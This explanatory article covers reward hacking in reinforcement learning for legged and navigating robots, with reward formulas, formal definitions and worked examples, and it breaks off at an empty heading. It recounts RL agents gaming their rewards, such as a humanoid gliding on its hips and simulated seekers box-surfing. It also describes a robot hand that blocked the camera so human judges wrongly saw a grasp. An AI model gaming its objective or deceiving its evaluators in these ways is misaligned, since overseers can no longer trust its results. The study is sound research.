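# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for robot locomotion and navigation

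## How robots learn to walk and navigate from a reward

Reward hacking in robotics occurs when a robot scores highly on the formula used to train it without doing what its designers wanted. It occurs in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to make four-legged and humanoid robots walk, and to make wheeled and legged robots travel to a goal without hitting anything. In both cases, someone must first write a formula for the reward, and that formula only approximates what they want.

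*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and the ground around it, at a given moment. The robot takes an action, physics determines the next state, and the reward function scores the result with a number. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. Real robots sense only part of the state (a camera covers only part of the world at a time), so in practice the policy maps observations to actions.

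In *Bridging the Gap*, a technical report from ETH Zurich (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026), the policy that controls the four-legged robot ANYmal receives 235 numbers fifty times a second. They include the body's velocity and tilt, the angles and speeds of twelve joints, the previous action, and 187 height measurements of the nearby ground. Three more specify the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The policy outputs twelve numbers, one target position per joint.

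Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, write the objective for a legged robot as the expected value of

Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 37% of its face value and one five seconds away for 8%. A walking policy trained this way is optimizing the next few seconds.

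### One round of training

Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, and on hardware each one is slow, costly and hard on the machine. Most groups therefore train in simulation. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Sabatini and colleagues call the "de facto standard" for legged robots. With their settings, one round goes like this:

1. The simulator runs 8,192 copies of the robot side by side. Each copy follows the current policy for 24 steps, about half a second, with some randomness in its actions so that it tries variations.
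2. At every step the simulator computes the reward. A copy that falls starts again.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. The difference between what a robot went on to collect and what the critic predicted is the advantage of the action. It is positive if things went better than expected.
4. PPO adjusts the policy network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so.
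5. The algorithm discards the data, and the next round starts with the new policy.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on the fourth step. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20% more probable there is nothing further to gain from it in that round. One lucky batch of data is then less likely to wreck a policy that was working.

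After 800 rounds, the simulated robots have taken a combined 157 million time steps, equivalent to about 36 days of continuous walking for one robot. PPO makes a behavior more likely if it earned more reward than the critic predicted, whether or not a person watching would call it walking.

### From simulation to the real robot

Moving a policy from simulation to a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. Simulators get friction, motor response and delays slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on these errors. A common precaution is domain randomization, or varying the physics from one simulated robot to the next. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a quadruped policy in about four hours on a laptop, varying the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1.25, motor strength from 80 to 120% of nominal, and body mass from one kilogram below nominal to three kilograms above.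 The policy also received an estimate of unmodelled loads on the joints. The physical robot crossed gravel, sand, grass and stepping stones, although the policy had trained only on flat ground.

A mismatch between simulated and real motion can make a navigation policy fail on the real robot. In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two navigation policies on a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped. The policy trained with the simulator's built-in motion model reached the goal without a collision in 4 of 20 trials. The other policy, trained in a simulator fitted to recordings of how the real robot responds to velocity commands, succeeded in all 20. It also had a short history of velocity measurements as input, so the better motion model may not explain the whole difference.

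### A walking reward, term by term

A walking policy is meant to follow the command. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of terms, and the ANYmal reward in Sabatini and colleagues has nine. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) describes much the same list as the default in IsaacLab, Nvidia's framework for robot learning, so these choices are not limited to one laboratory. The purposes in the last column largely follow the notes on a similar reward in *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026).

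| Term | Formula | Weight | Meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−‖command − velocity‖²/σ²), σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | Ignoring the commanded speed |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−(command − turning rate)²/σ²), σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | Drifting off the heading |
| Vertical velocity | (vertical speed)² | −2.0 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates | ‖angular velocity‖² | −0.05 | Rocking of the body |
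| Joint torque | ‖torque‖² | −0.00001 | Straining the motors |
| Joint acceleration | ‖acceleration‖² | −0.00000025 | Jerky joint motion |
| Action rate | ‖action − previous action‖² | −0.01 | Abrupt changes in the joint targets |
| Undesired contact | number of contacts on parts such as the thighs | −1.0 | Walking on anything except the feet |
| Foot air time | time the feet spend off the ground | 0.125 | Shuffling |

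The tracking term is 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls toward 0 as the error grows. With σ = 0.5, the term is 0.96 at an error of 0.1 m/s and 0.37 at an error of 0.5 m/s. A robot that stands still gets about 0.02 when told to walk at 1 m/s but 0.70 when told to walk at 0.3 m/s, so the incentive to move is much weaker at low commanded speeds.

The weights on torque and acceleration are small because they multiply large quantities. If each of twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800 and the penalty is about 0.05 per step, or a twentieth of the reward for perfect velocity tracking. The penalties are needed because simulated motors do not overheat or wear out. With only the tracking terms, the policy could vibrate its joints or slam them back and forth without losing reward, as long as the body moved at the right speed.

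In the version of the air-time bonus that Yang and colleagues use, each foot earns its time in the air minus half a second, and only when it touches down. A foot that lands after 0.7 seconds earns 0.2, and one that lands after 0.3 seconds loses 0.2, so quick shuffling steps reduce the reward. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) turns the bonus off when the commanded speed is below a threshold, so the robot can't earn it by marching on the spot when commanded to stand. The IsaacLab default keeps the bonus's weight low so that the gait can emerge on its own, according to *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*.

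The last component is the termination condition, which ends an episode early when the robot has failed. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a robot counts as alive while its base, hips and thighs stay clear of contact. Ending an episode on failure already penalizes the policy, because it loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. Humanoids fall more easily, so Sabatini and colleagues add an explicit penalty of −200 for them. On the Unitree H1 humanoid, perfect tracking of speed and turning earns 2 per step, and with γ = 0.99 an endless run of such steps has a return of 200. The penalty for one fall is therefore about as large as the return from tracking perfectly forever. Episodes also end when time runs out, but a robot still on its feet at the time limit has not failed, so the algorithm has to treat this case separately and still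 count the robot's future reward.

These weights vary between robots and between papers, and none comes from a theory of walking. For the smaller Unitree quadrupeds, the same ETH Zurich report sets the torque penalty twenty times higher than for ANYmal and cuts the air-time weight to 0.01. Yang and colleagues set the air-time weight at 1.0, equal to the weight on velocity tracking. Zhong and colleagues, whose quadruped carries an arm, lowered the tracking weight from 1.0 to 0.7 once the arm started training, because the robot now had to lean its body to reach for things as well as keep to its commanded speed.

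### A navigation reward

A navigation policy usually sits one level above the walking controller. It looks at the surroundings and the goal, and several times a second it issues a velocity command for the legs or wheels to carry out. A good example is Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, who built a simulator from 33.8 hours of first-person walking videos and trained a robot in it to cross city streets among pedestrians. Their reward has these main parts:

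- progress: 0.5 for every metre by which the robot gets closer to the goal, and minus 0.5 for every metre it moves away
- arrival: +5 for coming within 0.3 m of the goal
- collision: −5 for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle, which also ends the episode
- time: −0.01 per step, at ten steps a second

Two smaller penalties discourage driving backwards and abrupt changes in turning rate.

Leaving discounting aside, on a 15-metre trip the robot earns 7.5 for progress and 5 for arriving, and loses 1.2 for time at the average trip time of 12.2 seconds. The total progress reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so a long detour earns as much of it as a direct route. The time penalty makes the detour score lower. *GLST* (2026) uses a per-step penalty for the same reason, to discourage idling, detours and moving back and forth.

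A collision penalty can discourage a robot from moving at all. Under the reward in Wang and colleagues, the penalty is 1.8 for standing still until the 18-second limit and 5 for a crash, so a policy that still crashes most of the time may do better by not moving. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives its maze-running robot a reward of 0.02 for each step on which it moves forward faster than 5 cm/s, to discourage "standing still to avoid collision penalties". It also adds a small penalty to limit spinning.

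As with walking, the rewards vary from one group to the next. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 for a collision, so one arrival offsets ten collisions. Wang and colleagues give the two equal weight. Qian and colleagues use no time penalty. Distance is also measured differently. *RVN-Bench* measures it along the shortest walkable route, while the reward for the video-trained robot uses the straight line to the goal, so a robot going around a wall is sometimes counted as moving away from the goal.

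### Success rate, SPL and why designers do not simply reward success

Researchers judge the finished policy by measures other than reward, such as the success rate, which is the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches the goal under the rules of the test. The video-trained policy of Wang and colleagues succeeded in 92.6% of episodes from cities it had not trained on. It hit pedestrians in 3.7%, hit obstacles in 1.9% and ran out of time in the rest. In Arena, a simulator built by others, the same policy's success rate was 81.2%, and on a physical robot it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

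Success rate ignores how roundabout the route was. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), and recommended it as the primary measure for the field. Over N test episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats the original worked examples. A robot that succeeds half the time by the best possible route has an SPL of 0.5. So does a robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. One that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far scores 0.25. The video-trained policy scored 0.860.

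SPL is itself a proxy for good navigation. As *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, the shortest path is not always the fastest for a robot that has to slow down for tight turns. SPL also doesn't penalize pausing, because pausing adds no length to the path. *StopWatch* (2026) argues that using the shortest path as the standard for a robot searching for an object assumes that the robot already knows where the object is.

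Early in training the robot almost never succeeds, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no other terms, would give it almost nothing to learn from. Suppose an untrained policy in the video-based simulator picks its speed at random from the allowed range, forwards or backwards, ten times a second. After 18 seconds the robot will typically be about one metre from where it started, and the goal is some 15 metres away. Thousands of robots would all receive zero reward, the critic would learn to predict zero, every advantage would be zero, and PPO's updates would not favour any action over another. A progress term avoids this because even a small movement towards the goal gets a higher reward than a small movement away from it.

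*Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) similarly gives partial credit for closeness to the goal when an episode ends in a collision or a timeout. In *X-Nav*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) combine a broad goal term, which encourages exploration by rewarding the robot for being anywhere near the goal, with a narrow one that rewards stopping at the right spot. Starting with easy tasks also helps, but most designers still add the extra reward terms.

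A higher reward does not always mean that the robot does the task better. When Yang and colleagues compared their policy with an established alternative across a range of terrains and loads, the alternative earned slightly more reward per step (0.0145 against 0.0143). But when the robot's body had three times its normal mass, the alternative completed the course in 36.4% of trials, compared with 64.5% for their policy. Sabatini and colleagues report that high final rewards did not always go with natural movement, notably on the Unitree G1 humanoid, whose reward has eighteen separate weights. Designers build the reward from individually chosen terms as a proxy for the intended task, and PPO optimizes only the sum of those terms.

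## What counts as reward hacking in a robot

A robot has hacked its reward if it scores highly while failing its task. This definition doesn't specify how badly the robot has to fail, or compared with what. Formal definitions usually compare the proxy, which here is the reward the robot trains on, with the true reward, an imaginary score that measures exactly what the designer wants. Nobody can write down the true reward for a real robot. If designers could, they would train the robot on it instead. Assuming that it exists still helps, because researchers can then define "not what we wanted" by comparing numbers.

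### Three definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies A and B for which

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A).

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Whether two rewards are unhackable depends on the environment and the set of policies. Their example is a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the reward pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. If the reward pays for the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, even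 though the kitchen earns nothing.

Suppose an engineer commands a robot to walk at 0.5 m/s and trains it on the usual tracking term (with σ = 0.5) minus penalties for effort. The engineer's true reward is the distance covered in 20 seconds. The penalties and speeds are invented.

| | Policy A, strides | Policy B, creeps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Tracking term | 1.00 | 0.70 |
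| Effort penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Proxy reward per step | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| True reward | 10 m | 4 m |

Policy B earns more under the proxy and less under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair would still be hackable if B covered 9.9 metres, or if no training run ever produced B.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. Training a robot on the negative of the true reward, for example, would make it perform terribly, but few people would call that hacking. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy obtains less true reward than the reference policy does, so the reference policy's true reward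 is the threshold for failure.

Suppose the reference is an older, hand-written controller that spends equal time at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s, with the same effort at each speed. It covers 6 metres in 20 seconds, and the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.99 over its steps. If training on the proxy produces policy B, which covers 4 metres, the robot has hacked its reward. If the reference is instead a worse controller that averages 0.15 m/s and covers 3 metres, the correlation is still close to 1, but B now covers more distance than the reference. The same policy, trained on the same reward, then no longer counts as a hack.

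Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticize the definition because the reference policy is a free parameter, and a robot that falls below a very good reference may still be useful. A single reference also doesn't measure how far a policy falls short. With the 6-metre controller as the standard, a policy that covers 5.9 metres and one that never moves both count as hacks. They object to Skalse and colleagues' definition because knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

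Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does fit cases that most people would call hacking. In a traffic simulator, they used average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally. Optimizing speed led the autonomous cars to block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The median true reward over five training runs was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

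Both definitions treat the reward as the only thing that can go wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) defines a proxy more broadly, as any computable quantity that engineers use "to steer or judge learning in place of a physical target". A proxy divergence is a policy, or a population of policies, for which the proxy indicates success although the physical target is absent. Proxies include rewards, the rule that decides when a robot moves on to harder training tasks, the statistic in a test report, and the recorded motion a robot has to imitate. A badly built test can diverge from its target even without optimization. Bora illustrates the idea with a single simulated humanoid.

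Under Bora's definition, policy B is a divergence if the engineers read a reward of 0.65 as success and their target is walking at the commanded speed. They can reach that verdict without a second policy or a reference controller, but they must specify what reward counts as success and when the target counts as absent. The definition doesn't determine whether a robot that walks at 80% of the commanded speed has met the target.

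### The argument that nearly every reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues also proved that almost no proxy is safe by their standard. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy's return is a weighted sum. Each combination of state and action contributes its reward multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy visits it. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts.
2. The set of policies under consideration contains an open set. This means that it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by small changes in the action probabilities. The visit counts of these policies fill a solid region, with no direction missing.
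3. Within a solid region, a linear score that isn't constant has one direction of steepest increase. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.
4. So if neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, the directions must be the same, and the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

By this standard, a designer who writes a walking reward with nine weighted terms would have to get every trade-off right, including how much extra joint torque to accept for each additional centimetre per second of speed.

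The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, at least two actions, and an environment in which every state is reachable. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the current step. But a robot's joint angles vary continuously, and its sensors measure only part of the state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem in a different way and leaves continuous and partially observed states to future work. The finiteness assumption probably matters little, because a simulator stores every joint angle with finite precision.

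More depends on the second premise. For a finite list of policies the result reverses: Skalse and colleagues show that there is always some proxy that isn't constant, orders the policies differently from the true reward, and is still unhackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.)

A defender of ordinary reward design can reply that a robot's training doesn't cover all possible policies. The 800-round PPO run described earlier passes through about 800 of them, and a reversal between two policies that no run reaches does no harm. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they point out that behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is rarely a worry, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very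 unlikely to solve climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

The reply has limits. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets contains an open set. The finite result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the designer has written it. And nobody knows in advance which 800 policies a run will visit. Skalse and colleagues mention the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for which better optimization found a cartwheeling motion that outscored earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A reward that was harmless under one training setup can fail under a stronger one. The theorem rules out certifying a reward from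 its formula alone, but experiments are needed to measure how often robots hack their rewards.

### Failures that resemble reward hacking

A high score with a bad result, or a robot that refuses to move, can have several causes. A further measurement usually separates them.

| Outcome | Reward in training | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | The reward stays high under correct physics, and the task is still not done |
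| Simulator exploit | High | The same policy earns little, or fails outright, under correct physics |
| Poor local optimum | Lower than it could be | A policy that does the task would earn more under the same reward |
| Goal misgeneralization | High | On new tasks the robot moves competently to the wrong end and earns little |
| Acceptable surprise | High | The designer looks at the behaviour and is content with it |

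#### Simulator exploits

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In one, from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The reward for finding hiders was sound, but the simulator let seekers apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

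*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem by analogy with Skalse and colleagues, but with one reward and two sets of physics instead of two rewards and one environment. The simulator is exploitable if some policy earns more than another in simulation and less in reality. The paper proves that this is also nearly unavoidable on large policy sets. It then gives a formula for how large the reversals can get, based on δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality assign to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. In that case, a δ of 0.001 allows one policy to beat another by about 9 points in simulation and lose to it by about 9 points in reality. A δ of 0.01 allows gaps of about 50 points.

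These numbers show how small errors build up over a long horizon, but they are hard to apply to a robot. If a simulator is deterministic and puts a foot a micrometre from where it would really land, the two outcomes count as completely different and δ is 1.

Reward hacking is not always easy to distinguish from exploiting a flawed environment. In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing field had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers added walls around the field and a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say the case could be classified as either a flawed reward or a flawed environment, and they chose the second because the repair changed both. A navigating robot that slides along walls raises the same difficulty, because an engineer could either correct the contact physics or penalize the contact.

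#### Standing still

A robot that stands still when told to walk may be hacking its reward or may not have learned enough. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that high penalties on joint torque and velocity produced standing, which it describes as a good local minimum because small changes to the policy only made things worse. The remedy was to multiply the penalties by a factor that starts small and grows during training, so the robot learns to move before it learns to move efficiently.

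*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem and a similar solution. The reward is r_vel − k·r_pen, where r_vel rewards following the commanded velocity, r_pen is the sum of the penalties, and k rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the robot eventually faces the full penalties. If it still walks then, the final reward at least allows walking, and the earlier difficulty was in learning to walk. This doesn't prove that walking scores higher than standing, because a policy can also keep a good-enough walking gait when standing would score higher.

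A robot that stands still during training may later learn to walk without any change to its reward. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), the robot first learned to stand with minimal energy use, at around epoch 500, and then started to walk under the same reward. Someone who stopped the run at epoch 500 might have blamed the reward for the robot's failure to walk.

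Comparing the reward for standing still with the reward a working policy would receive shows whether a robot that stands is reward hacking or stuck in a poor local optimum. At a command of 0.3 m/s, standing still loses 0.30 per step of the tracking reward. If walking incurs more than 0.30 per step in extra penalties, standing is the better policy under the reward as written, and the robot is hacking it. If the extra penalties are smaller, the robot is stuck in a local optimum. At a command of 1 m/s, the penalties would have to exceed 0.98 for standing to be better. The same robot with the same reward can therefore be hacking at low speeds and undertrained at high ones, while at a command of zero, standing still is correct.

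The same calculation shows that standing still was never the best policy for the maze-running biped with the bonus for moving, though it was easy to learn first. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, the robot earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for each step in collision. Ignoring discounting, it could spend 200 steps against the walls and still break even on those two terms, before counting its reward for progress.

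*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that with an exponential tracking reward alone, its robot keeps moving cautiously and never crosses the obstacle. This fits either explanation. To choose between them, one would need to know the return of a policy that does cross, including the reward lost to falls.

#### Goal misgeneralization

A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of computer-generated mazes. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent still found its way through the maze, but it went to the upper right corner. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, but during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner produced the same reward, so the reward could not distinguish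 between the two goals. In another maze, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully while its reward became more and more negative.

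Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking because the reward falls instead of staying high. A delivery robot that always trained with its goal at the far end of a corridor could fail this way by driving to the end when someone asks it to stop halfway. The usual remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks, and rewriting the reward wouldn't help.

### Gaits nobody planned

Unplanned behaviour is sometimes what the designer hoped for. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move was so far from expert convention that some players suspected an operator error, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Examples from walking robots are less clear-cut.

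*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for many different gaits at once. It sorts policies by the share of time each foot spends on the ground and, for every combination, looks for the policy that moves forward fastest. One of its humanoids moves by jumping, with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%.

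The usual task ends an episode when the torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues later removed that rule to see what would happen, as they told Dharna and colleagues. They had assumed that no policy could keep both feet off the ground almost all the time. The humanoid fell over at once, lifted its torso and hands, and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

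If the intended task is walking, the robot failed it but still earned the speed reward. Speed is then hackable with respect to upright walking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a fast glide outscores a slow walk. The height rule exists mainly to save computing time and to keep a fall from obscuring the good steps before it, but it had also ruled out every way of travelling along the ground.

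Batra and colleagues, however, were looking for as many ways of moving as possible. The glide served that purpose because it filled a part of the map they had believed to be empty. Dharna and colleagues place the case among exploits of the environment and mention bugs in the physics engine, but their account of the glide describes no physical error and no attempt to reproduce it on hardware. Whether a real humanoid could slide on its hips would depend on the floor, the strength of its hip motors and what its casing can withstand.

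The Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, used its odd gait in the real world when it won the small-group 400-metre final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. It finished in 45.66 seconds, leaning forward with its hands up near its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), Han Gang, a motion control specialist at the company, said the team had designed the gait around a human-style arm swing. The robot moved away from that swing during training in simulation. Han said this was because swinging the arms fast loads and heats the shoulder joints and uses so much energy that the robot could not keep going for the full 400 metres.

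This gait is an acceptable surprise if the intended task is to win the race. It cannot be a pure simulator exploit, because it worked on a physical track. It also isn't a hack under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the planned arm swing is the reference policy and Han is right about the energy. However, Han's explanation came after the win, and the article doesn't give the reward or a timed run with the original arm swing. The same gait would be a failure if the company had wanted a robot that looks natural when it runs in public.

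### Who supplies the standard

Researchers could not have used the reward to decide whether either case was reward hacking. The hip glide is a failure or a success depending on whether they want walking or variety, and the recorded speed and foot contact are the same either way. Standing still under a command to walk is also a problem only because someone wanted the robot to walk, even though the reward shows whether it is stuck.

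Marklund and colleagues compare several standards that researchers use. Theoretical work tends to measure against the best possible policy, and by that standard policy B in the invented example falls 6 metres short. Marklund and colleagues prefer to compare against not deploying the agent. A parked robot covers no distance, so B is then an improvement of 4 metres, and only a robot that does damage falls below zero. Others compare against random actions, but Marklund and colleagues think this is a poor choice because the harm that random actions do varies so much between environments. A robot twitching its joints at random might only fall over in an empty laboratory, but it could hurt someone on a staircase.

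In practice, the people who built the robot usually set the standard, often after they have seen what it does. In a race, the organizers set the standard by timing the robots. The operator of a delivery robot on a public pavement may care about delivery times, while pedestrians care about having room to pass, so they could reasonably disagree about whether the same policy has failed. None of the definitions specifies whose preferences the true reward should represent.

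A person watching the robot can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The experimenters had to add visual depth cues before the judges could tell the difference.

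## Exploits of locomotion rewards

Many exploits of walking rewards come from a single term, or from one the designer left out, and changing or adding that term is often enough to fix them. The most detailed measurements come from Bora, who trained one policy for a simulated humanoid in four stages. The humanoid is 1.91 m tall, weighs 69 kg, and has eleven joints controlled by the policy (five in each leg and a waist joint that turns the upper body left and right). Training used PPO with 2,048 simulated copies and took about 14 hours on a laptop. Bora used one training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and did not test the policy on hardware, so the results show what can go wrong but provide little evidence of how often it does.

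### Drifting when told to stand

Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever its commanded velocity was zero. The cause was the shape of the tracking term, exp(−error²/σ²), the same bell curve as in the ANYmal reward. At a command of zero, the error is the drift speed v. Because the curve is almost flat near its peak, a small v lowers the term by only about v²/σ². If drifting also has a benefit proportional to v, for instance because stepping slightly forward is easier to balance than standing, then the benefit exceeds the loss when v is small enough, and some slow drift scores higher than standing still.

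The proof is short. Let g(v) be every other effect of drifting on the return, so that the total is

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v).

If a robot drifts at speed v, its total reward is f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v), where g(v) is the benefit of drifting. The bell curve exp(−v²/σ²) has zero slope at v = 0, so f′(0) = g′(0). If g′(0) is positive, the total reward rises as soon as the robot starts to drift. When the benefit is small, the drift speed that maximizes the total reward is about g′(0)·σ²/2.

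Bora's fix subtracts a penalty λ|v| when the command is zero. The slope at zero is then g′(0) − λ, so standing still scores higher than any slow drift if λ is larger than g′(0). The table uses σ = 0.5, Bora's weight of λ = 1.5, and an invented benefit of 0.5 for each metre per second.

| Drift speed (m/s) | Loss in tracking | Benefit of drifting | Net | Net with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
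| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.010 | +0.008 | −0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.025 | +0.015 | −0.060 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.050 | +0.011 | −0.139 |
| 0.20 | 0.148 | 0.100 | −0.048 | −0.348 |

Without the extra penalty, the speed that earns the most reward in this example is about 0.06 m/s, which would carry the robot almost four metres in a minute. Even at 0.2 m/s, the tracking term gives 0.85 out of 1. With the penalty, Bora measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s, or up to 2.4 metres a minute. The proof predicts no drift, but it assumes that drift is a single number the policy can set exactly, which is unrealistic because a balancing robot sways. Bora gives no drift speed from before the repair, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

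A designer could instead narrow the tracking reward's bell curve. Halving σ to 0.25 cuts the drift to a quarter but doesn't remove it. It also lowers the tracking reward for a robot 0.5 m/s off its commanded speed from 0.37 to 0.02, which leaves the robot little to learn from early in training.

Another option is a curve with a sharp peak. Ha and colleagues list both exp(−c·error²) and exp(−c·|error|) as common choices. The second falls at a rate of c right beside the peak, so the lost reward outweighs any benefit that grows by less than c per m/s of error. Green, Godse and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning Spring Mass Locomotion* to train a policy for Cassie, a two-legged robot of roughly human size. However, a walking body speeds up and slows down with every step, and the sharp peak penalizes these changes more than the bell curve does. With c = 2, which matches the bell curve's reward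 of 0.37 at an error of 0.5 m/s, a fluctuation of 0.1 m/s loses 18% of the reward, compared with 4% under the bell curve.

The bell curve is just as flat around other commands. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on humanoid sprinting, gives velocity tracking a weight of 5 with σ = 0.5 and adds a forward speed bonus with a weight of 2. If the bonus is proportional to speed and the tracking term has the usual squared form, the total reward is highest at about 0.05 m/s above the commanded speed. This difference hardly matters in sprinting, but it would matter for a robot that is supposed to stand next to someone.

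Some rewards penalize the joints, rather than the body, when the robot should be standing. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) subtracts half the sum of the absolute joint deviations from a default posture, but only when the commanded speed is close to zero. *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains a humanoid to cross beams and stepping stones, has a similar term that squares the joint angles and multiplies them by 0.05. If ten joints are each 0.1 radians (6°) out of place, the absolute penalty is 0.5 per step and the squared penalty is 0.005. The smaller weight and the squaring each account for a factor of ten. Because squaring shrinks small numbers, the squared penalty, like the bell curve, does little to discourage small deviations.

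### Joints that the reward ignores

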